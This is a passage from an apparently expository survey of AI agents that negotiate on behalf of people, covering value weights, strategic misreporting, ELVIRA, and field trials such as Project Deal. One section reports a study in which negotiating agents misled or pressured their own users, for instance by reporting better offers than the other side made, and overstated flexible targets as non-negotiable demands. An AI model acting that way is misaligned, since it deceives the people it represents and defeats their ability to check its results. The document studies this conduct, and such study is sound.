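So far Anna has had no reason to lie about her weights, because claiming that she cares only about efficiency would still get her the river road. But suppose her true weight on efficiency were 0.8. The Nash rule would then choose the highway, which is worth 0.13 to her, over the river road, which is worth 0.19. If she claimed a weight of 0.9, she would get the river road and halve Bram's gain.

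Learning from behaviour makes this kind of lie harder but doesn't rule it out. Suppose a mediator observes Anna's trips. To mislead it, she could once take a road that scores 0.1 better on efficiency and 0.6 worse on sustainability than the alternative. With her true weight of 0.8 on efficiency, that road is worth 0.04 less to her. A mediator that assumes the choice reflects her true weight concludes that it is above 0.857, so she gains 0.06 in the next bargain, and possibly more in later ones. A mediator that allows for untypical choices would need to see more such trips, so Anna would have to give up more to deceive it. She would also mislead her own agent if it learned from the same trips.

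She could also exaggerate her walk-away point. In the original example, where Anna's weight is 0.9, the city would have the highest product if she claimed an alternative worth −1.91. If she claimed −1.87, only the city would seem acceptable to her. But if Bram also claimed an alternative worth −1.80, he would appear to reject the city, and the agents would find no road that suits both. Anna and Bram would then lose the 0.17 and 0.29 they would have gained by being honest.

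Honesty is risky too. If Bram's agent has the information that Anna gains from anything above −2.05, it can refuse every road except the highway, because 0.04 is still better for her than nothing. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, explain that people withhold information because both sides share the benefits of disclosure but only the person who discloses can be exploited.

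To get around the problem, they tested asking for the information after the parties had made a deal. Once the price of a web domain is fixed, for example, a buyer can admit to being in a hurry without paying more. In their experiment, 344 people negotiated the sale of a domain in pairs. In half of the conditions, a language model (GPT-4.1) then interviewed each side in private and proposed a revised agreement, which took effect only if both accepted. Pairs accepted it 87% of the time. Participants in this group were 0.74 points more satisfied with their final agreement, on a seven-point scale, than those who kept their original deals. The revisions rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms.

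The model could not see the participants' instructions, so it had to infer their interests from the interviews and the earlier negotiation. But the instructions had assigned those interests, and participants could paste the instructions into the chat. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can identify people's assigned interests, which is easier than learning their own values.

Earlier programs had less success with the same idea. In one study that Yang and Nyarko describe, only 21 of 163 pairs who had missed a better deal went on to improve theirs. These programs relied on preferences that people had stated before the negotiation. In another early study, participants said their preferences had since changed, which made the suggestions unattractive. An agent that learned Anna's weights last year could have the same problem.

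A second round could not undo the damage from Anna's misread weights either. Once Bram has the highway, moving to the river road would halve his gain, so he would veto the move unless Anna offered him something else in return.

Current language models also often struggle to benefit from knowing the other side's priorities. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) tested agents whose preferences were weighted sums of contract features. Agents that knew their partner's preferences often identified the partner's priorities early and explicitly, but did not reliably use this knowledge to gain a bargaining advantage. This makes disclosing one's priorities less dangerous for now, though better negotiators would change that.

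For some principals, concealment conflicts with their values. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, describe an employee who values honesty but whose manager asks them to withhold information from a client during negotiations. Tzeng and Dignum regard complying as a short-term compromise that people make up for later. An algorithm that observed only that period would infer that honesty hardly matters to the employee. An agent that had learned how much the employee values honesty would have to choose whether to withhold information. The weights on time and fuel don't cover that choice, because honesty here concerns how to negotiate rather than which deal to accept.

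### Agents that combine values with personal gain

ELVIRA is a software agent for disputes over who may see a group photo on a social network. Each person in the photo has an agent and a preferred audience. An audience's utility for a person depends mainly on how many of the people they want to reach can see the photo and how close those people are to them. An audience also promotes or demotes four values, which in this setting mean getting one's own way, making others happy, protecting people's security and being open to compromise.

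Each person ranks the four values through a standard psychological questionnaire with 21 short descriptions of people. The top value is worth 4 points, and the others 3, 2 and 1. An audience that promotes someone's first and third values and demotes the other two therefore gets 4 − 3 + 2 − 1 = 2. The agent multiplies this number by the utility, and makes the result negative if both are negative. The agent of the person uploading the photo adds up everyone's results, recommends the audience with the highest total and explains why.

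In the designers' example, Alice's preferred audience has a total score of −35, while an audience that none of the three friends had asked for scores 31.5 and wins. Unlike the Nash product, however, adding scores gives more influence to someone with many close friends on the network, because that person's utilities are larger than those of someone with only a few.

The agents also share their scores openly. The designers justify this with evidence that most photo disputes are not hostile, and that people often care about what the others want. This assumption is reasonable among friends, but a stranger could use Anna's scores to exploit her.

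ELVIRA's designers ran two user studies. In the first, 64 people compared explanations for the recommended solutions to 192 disputes. They were more satisfied with an explanation of the solution's benefits, or of why the person's own preference had not won, than with a recommendation alone. Neither kind of explanation was clearly better overall.

The second study compared four methods with 335 participants, each of whom saw recommendations from only one:

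| Method | Participants | Acceptance compared with ELVIRA |
|---|---|---|
| ELVIRA | 85 | |
| Utility only | 82 | Lower |
| Values only | 85 | No significant difference overall |
| Uploader decides | 83 | Lower |

The differences in acceptance were small, with effect sizes between 0.18 and 0.30. Since the method that used only values did about as well, the study gives little evidence that people care about the utility part of the calculation. ELVIRA did much better on satisfaction with the output, but the questions were mostly about whether people understood how the tool worked, and ELVIRA was the only method designed to give full explanations.

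Participants imagined being in a photo, and a program generated the preferences of the other two people. The result had no real consequences for participants, and none of them had to face a friend who disagreed. The value rankings came from the questionnaire, so neither study tested values learned from behaviour.

### Language models as negotiators

Older negotiating programs usually have an explicit utility function. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) points out that a language model's utility function is often only implied by its instructions, for example when a prompt describes it as a negotiator who values long-term relationships. Instructions can also be explicit, as in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), where they contain a walk-away price and a utility formula for each agent. The weights learned for a person's values could be included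 in the same way.

Little research has tried using learned value systems in negotiation. Work on hidden preferences in negotiation tends to concern the other side's preferences. *PrefBench* (2026), for example, is a test in which a seller doesn't know how much a simulated buyer cares about each feature or when the buyer will walk away. Three studies from 2026 look more closely at agents that represent someone or reconcile opposed aims, but none inferred a principal's values from behaviour.

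In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined what changes when a user takes part in the negotiation. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games, such as selling a used car or dividing camping supplies. In half of the runs, each agent's prompt contained its user's preferences. In the other half, one of the agents had to ask its user, who could answer questions throughout and had to approve the deal. Another language model, which already knew the preferences, played the user, so the agent only had to ask for them, not infer them from choices.

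When an agent had a user, its side's payout rose by 13.7% on average. The largest gains, of 36% and 26%, came in two games about a single sum of money. There was no significant gain in two games where the players divide several kinds of goods and one player values them differently from the other. Those two games most resemble Anna and Bram's bargain, because doing well in them requires trading what matters less for what matters more. The user's presence seems to have made agents bargain harder without making them better at finding such trades.

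The agents also misrepresented flexible preferences as fixed demands more often when they had a user, in 17% of games compared with 3% without one. One user called a target "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable. If Anna's agent did this, it would present her weight of 0.9 as a refusal to take any road slower than the city, which would rule out the river road. This tactic was only weakly related to payouts.

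In 14.3% of games, agents misled or pressured their own users, for instance by reporting a better offer than the other side had made. The rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Misconduct towards the other side rose from 2.6% to 5.5%. Neither kind of misconduct brought higher payouts. A user who only replied "I'll leave it to you" got no better deal than an absent user, but the agent still misled or pressured that user in 8.6% of games.

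This is a problem for the idea that an agent can justify its results with a value system. Anna can check whether a trade between time and fuel suits her, but the check is useless if the agent has misreported what Bram offered. Pan and colleagues used a language model to detect the misconduct. They acknowledge that real users may behave differently from simulated ones.

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reach agreements between parties with opposed aims. They wrote 25 pairs of conflicting roles, such as minimising costs and maximising quality, and generated 1,100 dilemmas. Two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model each played one role and had up to seven rounds to agree. A separate model judged whether they had agreed and rated the solution from 0 to 5, with failed negotiations scoring zero. Training then made the model more likely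 to produce the kinds of dialogue that led to high scores.

The agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. A third model chose the trained model's way of resolving conflicts over the original's in 63% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. Training a single model for the same objective without negotiation made it worse than the original at resolving conflicts.

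The score measured "collective agency", a broad objective that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality, rather than how well a solution served each role. If agreement were the only measure, Anna and Bram would succeed by choosing any of the three roads, including the one that leaves Anna with 0.04. Anantaprayoon and colleagues warn that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. In one of their examples, a client confesses to a therapist a crime for which someone else is in prison. The trained model proposes persuading the client to go to the authorities voluntarily, which satisfies both roles only if the client agrees.

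*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a field trial in which agents negotiated for real people. In December 2025, Claude models interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. The agents then traded for a week without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

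Three parallel markets ran only for comparison. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer; the median price was $12. Haiku sold a broken bicycle for $38, and Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65.

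The participants hardly noticed the difference, and rated both models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. If people can't tell that their agent is a weak negotiator, their satisfaction is unlikely to show that the agent's weights are slightly wrong.

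People's instructions to their agents about how to bargain made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the gain came from the higher asking prices they had set. Buyers who asked for the same tactics paid no less. The stated prices had more effect than the stated style, which is some reason to give an agent definite trade-offs and not only a description of the principal's attitude.

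The interviews took less than ten minutes and did not always produce much detail, so the agents had to guess. One agent predicted its principal's taste in snowboards exactly but didn't know he already had one, so it bought him an identical board.
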